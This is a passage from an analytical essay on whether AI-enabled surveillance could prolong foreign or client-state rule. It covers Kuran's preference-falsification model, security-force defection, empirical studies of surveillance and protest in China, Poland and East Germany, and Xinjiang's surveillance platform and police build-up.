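Granovetter's model takes thresholds as given. *Sparks and prairie fires*, by the economist Timur Kuran (1989), explains where they come from and why outsiders cannot see them. In Kuran's model, people choose which side to support in public by weighing the resulting reward or punishment against the discomfort of misrepresenting what they believe. The reward or punishment depends on how many others publicly support that side. Nobody expects to change the outcome alone, so people keep hiding their dislike of a government (preference falsification) while the opposition looks small. This misleads the police as well as the neighbours.

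A society like this can have two stable states, one in which nearly everyone supports the government and another in which most people oppose it, with a tipping point between them. In one of Kuran's examples, people must expect half the population to back the opposition before the rest follow. In a second example, where the opposition has become better at rewarding its supporters, an expectation of 20 per cent is enough. Kuran suggests foreign money as one possible cause. Sponsorship by a rival power can therefore help a subordinate people even if no weapons arrive, by making them more willing to join the opposition while it is still small.

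Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). He argued that East Europeans had made their communist governments look invincible by hiding their dislike of them, and that opposition could grow very quickly once enough people lost their fear. He predicted that revolutions would continue to surprise everyone. East Germany's Stasi had some 90,000 staff and a large network of informers but did not stop the decisive demonstration in Leipzig on 9 October 1989. According to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, no group organised it. Police cannot prevent such a protest by detaining its organisers, although they could still identify and punish the participants afterwards.

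The theory is easier to apply after a revolution than before, because nobody can observe thresholds in advance and a theorist can make almost any uprising fit. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp criticised a related formal model of the East German protests for its unrealistic assumptions and lack of data. His own evidence, from surveys in 1990, suggests that the protesters had overestimated their chances of success. This is at least compatible with Kuran's emphasis on expectations, because people who overrate their chances will join a protest sooner.

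Kuran concludes that revolutions often begin when a government eases repression, because this lowers the danger for everyone at once. He attributes the French and Iranian revolutions largely to such lapses, and Gorbachev's reforms similarly lowered the danger for the Baltic movements. The Shah of Iran also vacillated over using force against the crowds, perhaps because he was ill. Automated penalties would continue even when rulers hesitated, so they might remove one common trigger of revolution, at least until someone in the hegemon's capital ordered a halt. Kuran also concludes that changing how large people expect a protest to be cannot always start a revolution. If too few people are privately hostile to the government, or if the rewards for loyalty are large enough, the protest dies down whatever size they expect. But a large enough fall in those rewards would always start a revolution.

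Under military occupation, most residents can guess that their neighbours want the soldiers gone, but they don't know who would risk resisting. Surveillance would therefore work mainly through fear of punishment. In a client state, where a local government claims to speak for the nation, people may be much less sure what their neighbours think, so Kuran's mechanism probably matters more.

### The problem of controlling armed agents

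David Hume observed that a sultan could drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his own guards by their opinions. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (Svolik 2012) starts from this remark. A ruler who faces a mass uprising needs an army strong enough to crush it, but an army that strong can also refuse orders, demand a say in policy or seize power. A weaker army threatens the ruler less but may fail to stop the uprising.

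Kuran's model weights each person's public stance by their influence, so soldiers also count for more than civilians. Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of the Iranian revolution, seems to have understood this. He told his followers to appeal to the soldiers rather than attack them, even if the soldiers fired. In Petrograd in February 1917, the regiments that normally protected the Tsar were at the front, and the discipline of the recruits who had replaced them collapsed when they met the crowds. The Tsar's government had counted on the army's loyalty and had no way to discover its mistake until it needed the army.

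Early arrests reduce the number of times a ruler must rely on soldiers to shoot protesters. Suppose, for illustration, that ten protest movements form in a decade and that any one which grows into a mass uprising forces soldiers to choose whether to shoot, with a 40 per cent chance that they refuse. If the police stop none of the movements, the chance of at least one refusal in the decade is over 99 per cent. If they stop five, it is still about 92 per cent. If they stop nine, it falls to 40 per cent, because the soldiers face the choice only once, although they are no more loyal than before. In this example, surveillance would have to be very good to reduce the risk of defection by much.

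Technology helps rulers, but it also helps protesters organise through phones and social media. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2023) include both effects in a model of preventive repression, meaning measures that stop opponents from organising. They conclude that advances in technology lead rulers to use more preventive repression and make it more likely to succeed.

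But prevention also requires agents. *Preventive Repression* (2018) models what can go wrong between a ruler and the security agencies that watch the opposition. Agents may use their position to gain political influence and so take a larger share of the benefits of power, or they may be corrupt. A hegemon that replaced a large garrison with a small surveillance agency would need fewer people to obey it, but each would have more leverage, because an engineer who can switch off the cameras can weaken its control more than an infantryman who refuses to fight.

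Foreign rulers can also avoid the problem by choosing who does the shooting. A client government whose own army is unreliable can call on the hegemon's troops, who have no relatives in the crowd and little prospect of governing the country. Domestic rulers bring in outsiders too. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian 2026) describes how, during the Iranian protests of January 2026, cameras did not keep millions of people off the streets and the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. The death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. Because surveillance had not prevented the protests, the outcome depended on whether armed men would obey.

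### When control stops being worth its cost

A hegemon that is free to choose keeps control as long as the benefit exceeds the combined cost of monitoring, force, intermediaries and outside penalties. The benefit can include bases, resources, markets and prestige, and avoiding whatever the hegemon would lose by being seen to leave. The figures below are invented, and the benefit of control is 100 throughout.

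| Situation | Monitoring | Force | Intermediaries | Outside penalties | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 110 | Release |
| AI halves monitoring and force | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 80 | Control continues |
| Outsiders add 25 in penalties | 10 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 105 | Release |

In the second row, AI keeps the subordinate under control without making anyone more loyal. In the third row, a rival power or a group of other states reverses this through sanctions or lost trade, without needing to defeat the surveillance system. As the cost of enforcement falls, the share of the remaining cost that depends on intermediaries and outsiders rises, from 45 per cent in the first row to 63 per cent in the second. But there is a limit to what a given level of outside penalties can achieve. If monitoring and force cost nothing, those penalties would have to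 rise from 20 to more than 70 to bring about release.

The four costs also affect one another, which the table doesn't show. Better monitoring may lower the penalties, because early arrests attract less attention abroad than a massacre. Cheaper surveillance may also reduce what a hegemon must pay for loyalty. Karpa and colleagues cite research on China in which better monitoring lets the state spend less on the public for the same reduction in the risk of revolt. But the intermediaries who run the system might be able to charge more.

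Security budgets are a poor guide to how much control a hegemon has. *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024) shows in a formal model that higher security spending can go with a weaker capacity to repress when the security services are corrupt or hard to control. An expensive surveillance programme could therefore mean that the hegemon has a firm hold, or that contractors and officials are pocketing the money.

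The condition also assumes that whoever decides bears the costs. If a small group in the hegemon's capital receives the benefits while taxpayers and conscripts bear the costs, control can continue long after it becomes a net loss for the country. A change of leadership can then end control even if the costs stay the same. In the second row, a new government that valued control at 75 would leave, even though the surveillance still worked as well as before.

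### How long subordination would last

How the routes combine depends on whether any one of them is enough for independence or they work only together. The following figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

Suppose a subject people has four possible routes to independence, each with a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in any year, regardless of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 per cent a year, and the median wait for independence is about 17 years. If AI closed three of the routes, the yearly chance would fall to 1 per cent and the median wait would rise to about 69 years. Most such peoples would still be free within a century.

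Now suppose that an uprising has a 10 per cent chance of occurring each year but succeeds only if the security forces defect, which they do 40 per cent of the time. The yearly chance of independence is 0.10 × 0.40, or 4 per cent, and the median wait is again about 17 years. If machines took over enough of the enforcement to cut the chance of a decisive defection to 2 per cent, the yearly chance of independence would fall to 0.2 per cent and the median wait would rise to about 346 years. People would rise up as often as before, but reducing this one probability would prolong subordination far more than closing three of the four independent routes did.

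The historical cases look more like the second calculation than the first, because pressure in one place usually needed help from another. This is unfavourable to subordinate peoples. But both calculations leave out political change within the hegemon. If there were a separate 1 per cent chance each year that the hegemon's own politics produced a government willing to give up control, the median wait in the last example would fall from 346 years to about 58. Independence would then most likely come from political change in the hegemon, over which the subordinate people may have little influence.

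The weakest assumption here is that the yearly chances stay constant. Crises tend to open several routes at once. If all four of the 1 per cent routes opened only in the same years, four would be no better than one, and the median wait would be 69 years from the start. The chances might also shrink as the technology improves. If the yearly chance of independence began at 4 per cent and fell by a tenth of its value every year, a subordinate people would have only about one chance in three of ever becoming independent. Something close to lock-in is therefore possible even if no route fully closes, provided that the chances fall fast enough and nothing reverses the trend. These models cannot show whether enforcement could keep improving for that long, which depends on technology and institutions.

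### What a feared ruler can know

All of this assumes that the hegemon can tell who is dangerous. The political economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that repression makes this harder, because frightened people pretend to be loyal. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) model this argument in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* In their model, when a regime is very repressive, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows how popular he is any longer. He must either mobilise his forces against a threat that may not exist or hold back when the threat may be real. But repression also helps him by directly preventing unrest.

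Anastasopoulos and Lian extend the objection to AI. A system trained on a frightened population learns from evasive, censored and manipulated signals. People change their slang, leave their phones at home and move to private chats, so last month's patterns go out of date. Officials also distort the data. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest, so a red code no longer indicated only a risk of infection.

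Anastasopoulos and Lian also make a statistical argument, that no increase in computing power can remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats. A system that is 99 per cent accurate, scanning a million people of whom 100 are real threats, would catch 99 of them and also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a hundred of those flagged would be dangerous. The argument seems right, but how much the false alarms matter politically depends on the ruler. A government that needs its citizens' goodwill cannot easily detain 10,000 innocent people, whereas a hegemon that wants only a quiet territory might accept detaining 1 per cent of the population, especially if it expects the population to hate it anyway.

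The reply to the information objection is that a ruler can use records of people's phone use, payments, travel and contacts to see what they do, instead of asking what they think. Pretending to be loyal in a survey is easier than acting loyal every day. Karpa and colleagues also describe a form of censorship in China that preserves some of the information a ruler needs. Censors left much criticism of the government online, where officials could read it, but removed posts that might lead to collective action. The central government could thus learn about grievances without relying entirely on regional officials or the security services, who have their own agendas. This could matter even more for a hegemon, because a client government has reasons to exaggerate both its loyalty and the threats it faces, and a hegemon with direct access to the client's data could check those claims.

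Behavioural data probably solves only part of the problem. It may show that someone has stopped going to official meetings or begun to meet a known activist, but it cannot easily show what that person would do if 10,000 people were already in the street. The person may not know either. In Granovetter's model, two nearly identical crowds can behave in opposite ways, so even small errors in estimating thresholds could ruin a forecast of an uprising.

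A hegemon can often prevent a revolt without predicting when it will happen. Anastasopoulos and Lian concede that AI is good at identifying people whom the state already suspects, and known activists are likely to include many of those who would act first. The hegemon can detain them if it has their names and a way to find them. The information problem therefore limits prediction more than prevention, and it leaves the hegemon most exposed to uprisings that begin, as in Leipzig, among people the state did not already suspect.

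## Statistical studies of surveillance and protest

Researchers can measure, at least roughly, whether police can prevent protests by finding the right people early. Most of the measurements come from China because police in different cities there bought face-recognition systems at different times, so researchers can compare places that had more of the technology with places that had less. Older evidence on secret police shows what happened to surveilled populations over decades.

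### Face recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 companies that make face-recognition software. In about 28,000 of the contracts, police or other security agencies bought from these companies. One contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people. The researchers measured unrest with GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. It contained 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

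When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' purchases of face-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, and their purchases of high-resolution cameras by about 0.4. Comparing prefectures directly would therefore be misleading, because those with the most police AI tend to have the most unrest, and the technology could look useless, or even harmful, when it was working.

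Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. Weather affects whether people turn out to protest, and the police can't control it. But it makes little difference on a day when nobody wants to protest, so the researchers combined 18 local weather measures with whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China on the same day. A statistical procedure then selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest, such as thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere. The researchers then tested whether the same favorable conditions for protest produced less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more AI.

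Each percentage below shows how much less unrest protest-friendly weather produced when a prefecture had one standard deviation more of the item on the left. The percentages come from dividing the study's coefficients.

| What the prefecture had bought | Reduction in the effect of the weather | Statistical strength |
|---|---|---|
| Face-recognition AI for security agencies | 25–29% | Significant at the 10% or 5% level, depending on the controls |
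| Security AI together with cameras | 62–70% | Significant at the 5% level or better |
| Cameras alone | None detected | Not significant |
| AI for banks, hospitals, schools and other public bodies | About 5% | Not significant |

If protest-friendly weather would add 20 incidents in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, it would add about 15 in a prefecture with one standard deviation more. Beraja and colleagues say that AI and cameras together halve the number, but their coefficients imply a larger reduction, to about seven or eight incidents. The result for cameras alone makes sense if the difficulty lies in identifying people, because without the software an officer still has to recognise the faces.

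The estimate for police AI alone is imprecise. In the baseline version, it very narrowly misses significance at the usual 5 per cent level, which it reaches in two of the other three versions. It is compatible with anything from almost no effect to a reduction of about half.

The effect also appears only when conditions favour protest. In average weather, more police AI was associated with almost no difference in unrest, and prefectures with more AI and cameras together had more unrest, probably because police bought the equipment where they expected trouble. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that police AI weakens a population's response to a shock than that it lowers unrest in general. Granovetter's threshold model would predict roughly this pattern if police used the software to find the people most willing to protest first.

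The weather is effectively random, but the AI purchases are not, and a police chief who buys face recognition may also recruit more informers. Beraja and colleagues tested several such alternative explanations. AI bought by other public bodies did not have the same effect, which makes it less likely that the result arose because technically advanced local governments are better run. Neither past unrest nor the career incentives of local leaders explained the result, and it held after an adjustment for police hiring. The researchers could not adjust for every tactic that police might have adopted at the same time.

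The unrest data have problems too. Only about a quarter of the events are protests, and the rest are demands, such as for a change of policy, and threats, such as to boycott. GDELT counts events without regard to size, so a march by 50 people can count as much as one by 5,000. It also depends on the press in a country where the state controls it. If police who can identify protesters can also keep reporters away, recorded unrest will fall even if actual unrest does not. Beraja and colleagues reply that their counts closely match those from Radio Free Asia, that censors have generally left local unrest alone, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. But the censors do delete posts that might lead to collective action, so this reply is only partly reassuring.

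The finding on police staffing may matter more for security-force defection than the finding on unrest. A year after buying AI, police departments hired significantly fewer officers and assigned a larger share of recruits to desk jobs instead of patrols. With fewer officers on patrol, there are fewer people who might refuse an order in front of a crowd. But only new hiring fell. The officers already on patrol stayed, and the departments still needed people to interpret the software's output.

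Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced an earlier generation of digital surveillance. After its introduction, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. Surveillance therefore did not clearly make control cheaper. Any savings came from public services, and a foreign ruler that never paid for those services would have less to save.

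Beraja and colleagues describe AI as one component of the state's capacity for coercion, and do not credit China's political stability mainly to it, at least not yet. Their data end in 2020 and cover face recognition, not software that can read and summarise millions of private messages.

### Later checks on the Chinese findings

No one appears to have published a formal replication of *AI-tocracy*. The nearest thing to an independent check is *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for a conference in August 2026. It used image-recognition software to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street-view photographs, then compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more face-recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially where cameras were densest, but camera density alone had no reliable effect on a city's total. The agreement with *AI-tocracy* is encouraging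 because the two papers use different measures of protests and cameras. But the city-level result is an association, and it could partly reflect which cities chose to buy the software, since the paper has nothing like the weather to separate cause from effect.

The street-level data show why cameras may seem to work without reducing protest overall. In the most heavily monitored places, cameras suppressed protest within about 200 metres. Some of it appeared to move 200 to 400 metres away, and the cameras had no effect beyond that. An occupier could therefore use cameras to keep crowds away from its headquarters without making people any less willing to assemble.

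In China, software has not replaced the local officials and neighbourhood workers who visit angry villagers. Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes* describes a points system for these workers. They lose one point for failing to keep records of their patrols, but two to five for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action. The accompanying statistical analysis found that more human agents made a complaint less likely to grow into unrest, while more cameras did not. It also found that digital surveillance reduced the number of protests, which conflicts with the finding that cameras alone have no detectable effect. The disagreement may come from how researchers measure cameras, or from which other tactics they adjust for.

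Technology also helps rulers deal with human agents who neglect their duties. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes work by Han Zhang, who calls the Chinese arrangement a "two-layer panopticon". One layer monitors citizens, and the other monitors the local police and neighbourhood workers, whose superiors previously had little way of knowing whether they patrolled or reported anything. If Zhang is right, AI can strengthen a ruler's hold on local intermediaries long before it can replace them. However, it would be easier to detect police officers who skip patrols than those who are waiting to see which side wins.

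### Secret police in communist Poland

Surveillance seems to have had the opposite effect on protest in Poland, where the secret police served a client government of the Soviet Union. Hager and Krakowski's *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (2021, corrected 2024) uses secret police personnel records for 297 municipalities in Upper Silesia, an industrial region in the south. They measured protest by counting strikes by the trade union Solidarność (Solidarity) between 1980 and 1986, and sabotage by people's failure to turn up for "voluntary" Saturday work. Each additional officer in a municipality was associated with slightly more protest (0.09 standard deviations) and slightly less sabotage (0.07).

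They proposed two reasons why surveillance might produce protest. Spying made people angry, and anger was the emotion most strongly associated with it in dissidents' testimonies. Spying also made people suspect one another. People whose friends took them for informers could clear their names by openly defying the government, and one dissident under suspicion went on a public hunger strike.

But the secret police may simply have sent more officers to places where they expected strikes. To rule this out, Hager and Krakowski turned to priests. The secret police relied on corrupted priests to spy and to recruit informers, and the Church decided which priest went to which parish, often because another had retired. The number of corrupted priests in a municipality should therefore predict the amount of surveillance there without depending on how rebellious the place already was. (Economists call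 such a variable an instrument, and the weather has a similar role in the Chinese study.)

The 2024 correction removed most of this support for the effect on protest. The original calculation included controls, such as wealth and ethnic diversity, in only one of its two stages. With the controls in both stages, the estimated effect of surveillance on protest fell from 0.154 to 0.038 and was no longer statistically significant. The estimated effect on sabotage grew stronger. Hager and Krakowski point out that the corrected analysis has only 216 municipalities, too few to detect a modest effect, and that they have other evidence for the link with protest. These points are fair, but their other statistical evidence is more open to the objection that officers went where trouble was likely.

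The finding that surveillance reduced sabotage is now the better-supported result, and it looks like ordinary deterrence. Hager and Krakowski attributed the reduction to discipline among protesters, since Solidarność and other dissident groups told members to avoid illegal acts that would give the government an excuse for violence. But the sabotage figures in the priest analysis cover 1975 to 1979, and Solidarność was founded in 1980. Earlier dissident groups may have had some influence, but fear is a simpler explanation.

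Even so, surveillance did not prevent a mass movement. In 1981 more than a quarter of Poles belonged to Solidarność.

### Dictatorships in general, and the Stasi

*Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl, 2024) found that having a secret police was associated with less protest in a study of 111 non-democratic countries between 1962 and 2010. It counted an agency as secret police if it targeted political opponents, answered directly to the ruler, hid its members and operations, specialised in surveillance, and used methods such as arbitrary arrest and torture. The study compared each country at times when it had such an agency with times when it did not. The drop in protest associated with having one was larger than the drop in Poland or Estonia when they became independent and their protesters had got what they wanted.

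The result held under most of the alternative methods Choulis and colleagues tried, but it was less precise when they compared only years under the same regime. New rulers often abolish the secret police they inherit, so some of the drop may come from the change of regime. The measure also combines surveillance with torture and disappearances, so it cannot isolate the effect of surveillance. The result need not contradict the Polish study. A country with a secret police may have less protest than it would without one, even if adding officers to a town that already has several only makes people angrier.

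Surveillance by the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had effects that outlasted the state. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) compared counties on either side of internal district borders, where the number of informers differed for administrative reasons. After reunification, people in the more heavily spied-on counties trusted other people and public institutions less and had lower incomes and higher unemployment. In *The Legacy of Surveillance*, Marcus Jacob and Marcel Tyrell linked a higher density of informers to lower election turnout and less involvement in associations.

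Trust matters for mass mobilization because people need it to plan anything illegal together. But low trust did not save the East German government in 1989, when crowds formed without organisers. Repression could even spur protest, as political imprisonment did in East Germany, according to a study by Steinert and Dworschak cited by Choulis and colleagues.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from whether people know about the surveillance. Hidden surveillance frightens nobody, but it lets police arrest organisers without warning. Visible surveillance can discourage people the police have never heard of, but it can also anger them. In Upper Silesia, people usually found out that someone was spying on them. In China, according to Guo and Kostka's *Knowing Is Disturbing*, the state conceals most digital control from the public and presents the rest as normal. People can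 see a camera on a pole but not the software that matches a face to a name, so face recognition may let police make such arrests while causing less anger. Drawing on research on public opinion in China, Zhan and Chen (2025) warn that overly intrusive technology may still provoke resistance.

Fear of being watched affects what people will say. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports a survey experiment in Kazakhstan in which perceived surveillance discouraged political expression. *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, also by Karpa, describes the survey, which had 5,025 respondents in November 2023. The result supports Kuran's account of preference falsification, but answering an interviewer differs from deciding whether to join a demonstration.

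Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two Chinese pilot projects that coincided with national surveys. New surveillance made people significantly more compliant with everyday rules, but the effect faded as they got used to it and reassessed the risk of disobeying. Reinforcing the surveillance did not restore the initial increase. A study that covers only the first year or two after installation may therefore overstate the deterrence that a foreign ruler could expect over 30 years. Arrests of organisers might not lose their effect in the same way, because they do not depend on fear. The damage to trust in East Germany also lasted for decades, so surveillance could leave people poorly organised even after it stopped frightening them.

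The number of discontented people probably matters too. Many Chinese protests concern unpaid wages, land or a local official, and the police may end one by detaining a few organisers while someone settles the complaint. Where millions share the same grievance, as in Poland in 1981, other people can take the organisers' places. This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies tests it by directly comparing a population with few grievances to one with many.

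Finally, machines may affect protest differently from informers. In the Polish theory, people protest to clear their names with friends who might suspect them of informing. Cameras don't create that suspicion, so people watched mainly by machines might have one less motive for open defiance. Automated surveillance might also leave more trust between neighbours than the Stasi did, which would make protest easier to organise once people had another reason for it.

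### Movements' own use of AI

Protesters can also use AI. Chenoweth (2025) suggested in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* that it could help them write messages, find legal help, notice signs of infiltration, rehearse a plan before anyone takes a risk, and work out who supports a ruler and which of those supporters might waver. Several of these uses are directly relevant to the exit routes. For example, a movement that knew which police commanders were unhappy could concentrate on winning them over.

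The examples so far are more modest. In Russia in 2018, a group trained software to examine video from polling stations and found hundreds of cases of apparent ballot stuffing. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) mentions a chatbot that Belarusian activists presented as an election candidate, and AI newsreaders that reported on repression in Venezuela in 2024. The Belarusian and Venezuelan projects had an advantage, because police cannot arrest a chatbot or recognise the face of a journalist who never appears. The three projects brought publicity, but none removed the government it opposed.

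There is almost no evidence yet on whether AI makes a movement more likely to win. Chenoweth and colleagues call for rigorous evaluations, and their working group planned one for the autumn and winter of 2026. Participants in their workshop thought that movements were behind governments in adopting AI, and some worried that activists would rely on it instead of the personal relationships that keep a movement together. Social media is a discouraging precedent because the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell as its use spread, even though it let activists reach millions of strangers.

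Governments and activists also start with different resources. A government can combine AI with identity records, phone data and the power to arrest, and it can shut down the internet when a movement depends on online tools. Activists could run open-weight models on their own computers during a shutdown, but they still couldn't send the results to many people. AI serves both sides, but there is considerably better evidence that it helps rulers than that it helps movements.

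### What carries over to foreign rule

The basic finding probably applies to foreign occupation too, since software that matches faces to names also works for a foreign police force if it has the cameras and the records. The size of the effect is much less certain. Chinese officials can often settle a local dispute by paying overdue wages or replacing a manager. Under occupation, the main grievance is the occupation itself, which no neighbourhood worker can settle. An occupier without willing local helpers would also have the technical part of the Chinese system but not the human part.

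The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) makes a similar point about exports. Chinese equipment is cheap and would substantially improve surveillance in other authoritarian states, but would not by itself give them China's capabilities, which also depend on the Communist Party's organisation. A client government with its own local party and police could come closer than a foreign army, so the findings on domestic rule apply best to client governments and least to direct military occupation. There seems to be demand for this kind of help, since Beraja, Kao and colleagues found in separate work on trade that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest.

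These studies all measure protests, which come several steps before a government falls or a people becomes independent, and none measures either outcome. The earlier illustration, in which uprisings succeed only if the security forces defect, gives a rough sense of scale. The median wait for independence there is about 17 years. It would rise to about 23 years if surveillance made uprisings a quarter less likely, and to about 43 years if it made them 60 per cent less likely. This assumes that an effect on small local incidents applies equally to national uprisings, which it may not. Still, effects of the size found in China would lengthen subordination by years or decades, which supports the weak claim of permanence but is far from lock-in.

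Such figures would be too low if surveillance works better where the state uses it more intensively than in an ordinary Chinese city. *AI-tocracy* provides little evidence on this because Beraja and colleagues left provincial contracts out of their main analysis. In Xinjiang, where many residents regard the Chinese government as foreign, the provincial authorities signed almost 40 per cent of the AI security contracts.

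## Surveillance and automated force in Xinjiang, the Palestinian territories and occupied Ukraine

Xinjiang, the Palestinian territories and Russian-held parts of Ukraine are among the places where governments have most heavily surveilled people who largely reject their rule. Their legal status differs. Other states accept that Xinjiang belongs to China, although many Uyghurs, the region's largest Muslim people, do not. The International Court of Justice and nearly all governments regard the West Bank and Gaza as occupied. Israel calls the West Bank disputed and says it stopped occupying Gaza when it withdrew its settlers and soldiers in 2005. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more Ukrainian regions in 2022, and 143 states voted in the UN General Assembly to reject the 2022 claims.

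Each population's legal and political position probably affects how it could escape subordination as much as the surveillance does. Uyghurs have no recognised right to independence and no state sponsor. Palestinians have a recognised right to independence and several state sponsors. Ukrainians under occupation have a state whose army is already fighting and could free them without an uprising.

### The platform in Xinjiang

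Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to combine state data on residents and pick out people to investigate. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Human Rights Watch's 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The organisation obtained a copy of the phone app officials used to communicate with the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it. The analysts had no password and never connected to the police servers, so they could see what officials had to collect and investigate, but not what the central computers did with the information.

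The platform tracks people's movements through cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones. It also draws on data from electricity use, petrol stations and, apparently, parcel deliveries. Officials enter other details by hand, including a person's blood type, the colour of their car, their religious practice and their contacts abroad. The platform links all of this to the person's national identity number. It seems to collect data on everyone in Xinjiang, but the people held in the mass detentions were Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims.

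For a system that collects so much, its decisions are crude. Much of it appears to run on rules of the form "if a, then b":

1. A record matches a rule. The driver of a car is not its registered owner, say, or a household uses more electricity than normal.
2. The platform sends an "investigative mission" to an official's phone.
3. The official visits the person or their relatives, asks questions, may search a phone, and records whether anyone seems suspicious.
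4. Police and other officials decide whether to leave the person alone, restrict their movements or detain them.

Only the first two steps are automatic. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compare AI systems from six countries in *From Democracies to Autocracies* and argue that this combination of advanced data collection and inaccurate rules made mass detention possible.

According to a police bulletin leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention. The Chinese embassy in London called the leaked documents fabrications. If they are genuine, the authorities detained about two thirds of the people flagged despite the risk of false alarms.

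China presents the programme as counter-terrorism. Uyghur militants carried out attacks in Beijing, Kunming and Urumqi in 2013 and 2014, and the government claimed in a March 2019 white paper that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Human Rights Watch says, however, that many of the behaviours the platform treats as suspicious, perhaps most, have no clear relation to terrorism. These include avoiding the front door, not socialising with neighbours and using any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp.

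Chinese officials told a UN committee in August 2018 that re-education camps did not exist and that minor offenders were learning job skills in vocational centres. China Brief's *Xinjiang’s Re-Education and Securitization Campaign*, Adrian Zenz's analysis of the region's public accounts, found that spending on vocational education fell in 2017 while spending on prisons doubled. In late 2019 the regional government announced that all the "trainees" had graduated. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity, a conclusion China rejected.

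### Who runs it, and what it costs

Xinjiang's build-up of technology coincided with the largest police recruitment drive in the region's history. Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary in August 2016, and in his first twelve months Xinjiang advertised 100,680 security jobs, compared with 64,505 in the previous ten years. These figures come from *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs* (Zenz, 2018), testimony to the US Congress that draws on a study with James Leibold. About 86 per cent of the new hires were assistant police, who patrolled, staffed checkpoints and worked from small "convenience police stations". Xinjiang had built or renovated an estimated 7,300 of these stations by March 2017, and the densest city centres had one every 300 to 500 metres.

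| Group | Estimated number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Police of all grades in Xinjiang, 2017 | About 113,000 (478 per 100,000 residents) | Zenz |
| Officials sent to visit and watch households since 2014 | 200,000 | Human Rights Watch |
| People working on neighbourhood surveillance "grids" in Urumqi | 86,000 | Zenz |
| People watching Urumqi's 160,000 cameras, 2016 | 1,000 | Zenz |

The groups overlap, so the numbers do not add up to a total. The last two rows show that machines saved labour in watching cameras but not in grid work. There was one person watching for every 160 cameras, or for nearly 500 if they worked in three shifts, which is possible only if nobody looks at most of the footage. But Urumqi had 86 grid workers for each person watching cameras, or roughly one grid worker for every 40 residents.

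Zenz estimated the police figure by assuming that the authorities filled three quarters of the posts they advertised and that 3 per cent of officers left each year. The Uyghur Human Rights Project (2023) points out that the figure omits the People's Armed Police and the forces of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that runs its own settlements. Zenz gives the national average as 212 per 100,000, but his assumed national total of 2.625 million officers works out to about 190, so the gap between Xinjiang and the rest of China may be slightly wider than he claims. China disputes Zenz's work and has imposed sanctions on him, but these numbers come from its own job advertisements and budgets.

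Police departments elsewhere in China hired fewer officers after buying AI, but Xinjiang hired more while also spending heavily on equipment. Its domestic security budget rose from 5.45 billion yuan in 2007 to 30.05 billion in 2016 and 57.95 billion in 2017, according to a Jamestown Foundation article republished by the Tibet Policy Institute. Some of the earlier growth may have been catching up, because western China's security apparatus was under-resourced in the early 2000s, but that can't explain the near doubling between 2016 and 2017.

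Most of the 2017 spending increase went to buildings and other investment. Police wages contributed little, possibly because assistant police are paid under other budget headings. China Brief's analysis compared sampled counties on the categories of spending that had grown most. This spending rose from 275 to 1,191 yuan per person in counties where Muslims made up more than 35 per cent of the population, and from 272 to 349 in the others.

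It is harder to tell what control costs now. Associated Press reporters who visited Xinjiang in 2021 found that many checkpoints and street-corner police stations were gone but people were still afraid. This could mean that the state had replaced guards with software, or that it had already imprisoned the people it feared. In 2022, Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang together still averaged more than three times as much internal security spending per person as the rest of China, a slightly wider gap than ten years earlier. So there is no sign yet of large savings.

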